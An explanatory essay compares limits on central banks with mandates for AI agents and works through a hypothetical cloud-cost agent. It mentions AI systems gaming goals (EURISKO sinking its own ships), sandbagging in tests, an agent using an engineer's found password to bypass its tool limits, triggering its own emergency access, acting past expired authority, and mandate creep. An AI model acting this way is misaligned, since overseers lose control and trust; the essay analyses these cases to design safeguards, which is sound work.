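*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2021) argues that nobody can turn "keep the system safe" into precise instructions, because officials learn what they should have guarded against only after a crisis begins. Human officials can then change their objectives, which a machine with fixed objectives cannot do. The paper assumes that the machine is a program that maximises a formula. A modern language model can work with a vague instruction, but it must then decide for itself what safety requires, which is a form of goal independence.

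An inflation target is much easier to specify, because it is a single number that statisticians already measure. The VoxEU column predicts that AI will help with monetary policy, mainly by collecting data and preparing forecasts for the committee, and says the greatest danger is in financial stability. In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, Danielsson argues that AI may eventually give better advice than human staff on typical interest rate decisions, but would have people handle rapidly rising inflation, because a central banker may face it only once in a career.

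A goal that is easy to write down can still place few limits on how it is pursued. In the 1980s a program called EURISKO won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could manoeuvre better. Danielsson and Uthemann recount that each of its three victories led to a change in the rules. The program was stopped only when its creator, Douglas Lenat, was told that he and his program were no longer welcome.

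### Where the comparison holds

Central banks and AI agents both use tools that can serve many purposes. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that a delegate could use its power for more purposes than it is allowed to. This is true whether or not the delegate is human.

Agencies and AI agents can also both decide which actions serve their goal, as the ECB did with its transmission channel and Mythos 5 did when it treated strangers as part of a test. Caputo's requirement of true reasons might work better on AI, because investigators can record a model's written reasoning and study its internal workings. But Danielsson (2025) warns in *AI and financial stability* that the explanations an AI system gives afterwards are partial and often misleading. A reviewer therefore needs an independent record of what the agent did as well as its account of why.

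Central banks' emergency powers often outlasted the emergency, partly because others came to depend on them. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI replaces human experts, the loss of their skills and the money already spent make it hard to take the work back. If the cloud-cost agent runs for two years, the firm may no longer employ anyone who knows which servers are safe to turn off. The VoxEU column predicts that an AI in charge of financial stability will need a kill switch "but probably will not get one". The Fed's difficulty in shrinking its bond holdings suggests that these forecasts are plausible.

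The principal often gains too when an agent's mandate grows. Congress found it convenient to send pandemic money through the Fed, and a firm saves on wages whenever it gives an AI agent another task. Danielsson doubts promises such as "we will always have a human in the loop" when breaking them would save a lot of money. Even a firm that keeps the promise can lose real authority if the AI system chooses which options managers see and how to present the trade-offs, as *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out.

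### Where it breaks down

Many limits on central banks work because officials have something to lose. Danielsson notes that a legislature can question them, and that they can lose their jobs, their reputations and even their freedom, whereas an AI system "will not care". Having to write an open letter embarrasses a governor, but an AI agent could write one with no visible discomfort, so its reports help only if a person acts on them. Penalties can still influence the companies that build and use the agent, which is one reason Kolt wants clear rules on liability.

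Committees are also harder to copy than they look. Suppose three people each make a bad decision 10% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of them will be wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8% of cases. Three copies of one model that share the same blind spot will still be wrong in 10%. Danielsson makes a similar point about central banks, whose members bring different experience to a decision. An AI committee would need models that fail in different ways, and three models from different companies may still share much of their training data.

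Agencies move slowly and mostly in public. Litigation over the ECB's bond purchases took years, but the courts could still attach conditions because the purchases were continuing. An AI agent can delete a database before an engineer can read its report. Limits that software enforces before an action therefore matter more for AI agents than for agencies, and review afterwards matters less.

A firm can test an AI agent in ways that no legislature can test a central bank. It can make 1,000 copies, give each the same mandate and a simulated crisis, and reset them afterwards. If none of them oversteps its mandate, the true rate of overstepping is probably below 3/1,000, or 0.3%, by the statistical rule of three. That would still allow up to 30 breaches in 10,000 real tasks. The rule also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev,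 Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research in which models deliberately underperformed in tests. A central bank also behaves differently when it knows it is being watched, but this matters less because people watch it nearly all the time.

### A mandate for the cloud-cost agent

The firm in the cloud example could combine these lessons in one document. Suppose its monthly bill is £50,000.

| Clause | What the mandate says | Similar limit on a central bank |
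|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cut the monthly bill to £40,000 without slowing the website | Britain's 2% inflation target |
| Measure | The provider's invoice, and page speeds from a monitoring service that the agent cannot change | Inflation figures from government statisticians |
| Permitted tools | Read billing and usage reports; turn 60 listed servers on or off; no command line | The Fed's list of assets it may buy |
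| Forbidden actions | Deleting data, using another person's password, creating accounts, changing its own permissions, or getting another agent to do any of these | The ban on ECB lending to governments |
| Budget | At most £200 a month on extra servers, and at most five servers switched on or off per hour | The Bank of England's daily limit on gilt purchases in 2022 |
| Expiry | All access ends after 30 days | The twenty-year charters of early American central banks |
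| Extension | Only the head of engineering may renew access or add tools and tasks, in writing | The Treasury Secretary's approval of the Fed's emergency loans |
| Reporting | A daily list of actions, refused requests and all access held; an immediate report if the agent gets stuck | The Bank of England's open letters |

The ban on using other agents guards against authority expanding through delegation. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* warns that this can happen as one delegate passes authority to another, unless each step has clear limits.

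Different clauses depend on different parties. The cloud provider's software can enforce the tool list, the budget and the expiry date. The agent itself has to respect the goal and most of the prohibitions, since software can block the agent's own account but cannot easily detect when the agent uses somebody else's password. Managers have to read the reports and consider extensions carefully.

### Trial one: a blocked tool

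After two weeks, the agent has cut the bill to £44,000 a month. The provider then changes its system, and the switch for turning servers off stops working. Among the usage reports, the agent finds an engineer's password for a command line that it could use to turn off the remaining servers.

The tool list fails here because it limits only the agent's own account. The ban on using other people's passwords does apply, but it is only an instruction, and in the UK AI Security Institute's replays an explicit order stopped most attacks but not all. The measure doesn't help either, since the invoice would be lower whichever password the agent had used.

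The reporting clause is the most useful because it gives the agent an approved way to stop. But the goal undermines the clause by counting £44,000 as a failure. Britain handles this better by letting the Bank of England miss its target and explain why. The firm could add to its instructions that a report on why the target is out of reach also completes the task. It should also remove the password from the reports, which would protect the password better than any wording could.

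### Trial two: an outage at night

At two in the morning, a fault at the data centre disables half the firm's web servers. The website becomes very slow, and the firm loses £3,000 in sales every hour. The agent can turn on spare servers, but fully restoring the service requires moving the website to a backup data centre, which needs administrator rights. The head of engineering is asleep.

The agent's goal mentions website speed, so it could argue that taking administrator rights is part of its job. The tool list blocks this time's attempt, as long as there are no stray passwords. But two other clauses prevent the agent from doing something useful. The limit of five servers an hour was meant to stop it from turning off too much at once, but it also means that turning on 20 spare servers takes up to four hours. If those servers cost £40 an hour in total, the £200 budget lasts only five hours.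 The extension clause fails because the only person who can approve more access is unavailable.

Part of the solution is to apply the hourly limit only to turning servers off. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on actions that are hard to undo. Turning on an unnecessary server costs a few pounds, and the agent can turn it off again.

The firm could also agree on an emergency power in advance. Danielsson recommends something similar for central banks, with lending facilities that open automatically under published rules, because AI could shorten a financial crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. The firm could program the provider's software so that, after the monitoring service has recorded ten minutes of slow pages, the agent gets one extra tool that moves the website to the backup centre. The agent would never hold general administrator rights, and the tool would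 stop working after two hours and stay locked until an engineer had reviewed what happened.

Danielsson warns that participants can game a badly designed trigger. The cloud agent could unlock its own emergency tool by turning off enough servers to slow the website, deliberately or by mistake. The software should therefore first restore any servers the agent recently turned off, and unlock the tool only if the website is still slow.

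The two-hour limit may not stop an agent that is already partway through a task. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes systems that check an agent's authority when a task begins but not when the agent acts. A person who loses authority halfway through a job stops, but an AI agent with nobody to consult may continue. The provider's software would have to check the time limit before every action, and the firm would need a safe way to halt a half-finished move.

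### Trial three: a manager adds tasks

The agent does well, and the finance manager also asks it to look for savings on software licences. The next month the manager asks it to check suppliers' invoices, and the month after that to pay them. This is mission push, and each request is reasonable.

The extension clause stops the finance manager as long as the software enforces it. The agent itself is a poor safeguard. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. They think this zone is wide in current AI systems, which comply with a request unless it clearly breaks a rule.

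The clause has no effect if the head of engineering likes the idea. After three signatures, an agent that the firm set up to turn off idle servers can spend the firm's money. The expiry date lets the firm reconsider every month, but renewal can easily become a habit, especially if the savings make the head of engineering look good. The daily report lists all the agent's access, so anyone who reads it can see that access growing, but perhaps nobody will read it.

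A second signature would help if it came from someone who gains nothing from the savings, such as the head of security. The firm could also make each renewal cover the agent's whole list of tools and tasks, so that managers have to justify the full list and not only the latest addition. A different agent with its own mandate should probably pay suppliers. None of this would stop a firm whose managers all want the agent to do more. When a central bank expands, some of the legislators, courts, journalists and rival agencies around it usually object, but a private firm may have nobody to object when its agent takes on more.

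### The cost of standing still

Limits can also cause harm by preventing a delegate from acting. Hansen found that unemployment rose most in banking crises where independent central banks had the strictest inflation mandates. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a study by the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, who found that politicians and courts tend to accept suspending the law when it blocks the most effective response to a financial crisis. Political leaders usually take charge at that point, because only they have the legitimacy to change the rules or redistribute large sums. Legal limits on agencies are therefore less rigid than they look. Software limits on an AI agent may be more rigid, unless the firm names someone who can lift them at any hour.

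The firm can compare the costs by using the guide's definition of delegation risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by the damage it would do and adds up the results. Suppose it expects two outages a year like the one in the example, and each time the agent waits three hours for an engineer. Waiting then costs

2 × 3 × £3,000 = £18,000 a year.

Permanent administrator rights would avoid most of this cost. But if the agent might use those rights to destroy data worth £1 million, they are worth granting only if the chance of that is below 1.8% a year. The Delegation Risk Framework acknowledges that such a calculation is only as good as its estimates, and a firm can hardly tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

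With the emergency tool, the decision depends less on that estimate. If the tool shortens each outage to 20 minutes, the yearly cost falls to £2,000, and the agent has the extra power for at most four hours a year. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues argue that the decision to delegate should depend on how far an AI system's values differ from the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", the actions available to it. A firm cannot quickly improve an agent's values or beliefs, but it can widen the agent's reach for two hours and then narrow it again.

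An emergency power prepared in advance covers only the emergencies that somebody foresaw. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using fixed checks when conditions are stable and referring decisions to a person case by case when they are uncertain. For the cloud agent, that means paying an engineer to be on call. If the backup data centre fails as well, the agent should wake the engineer and wait, even though each hour costs the firm £3,000.
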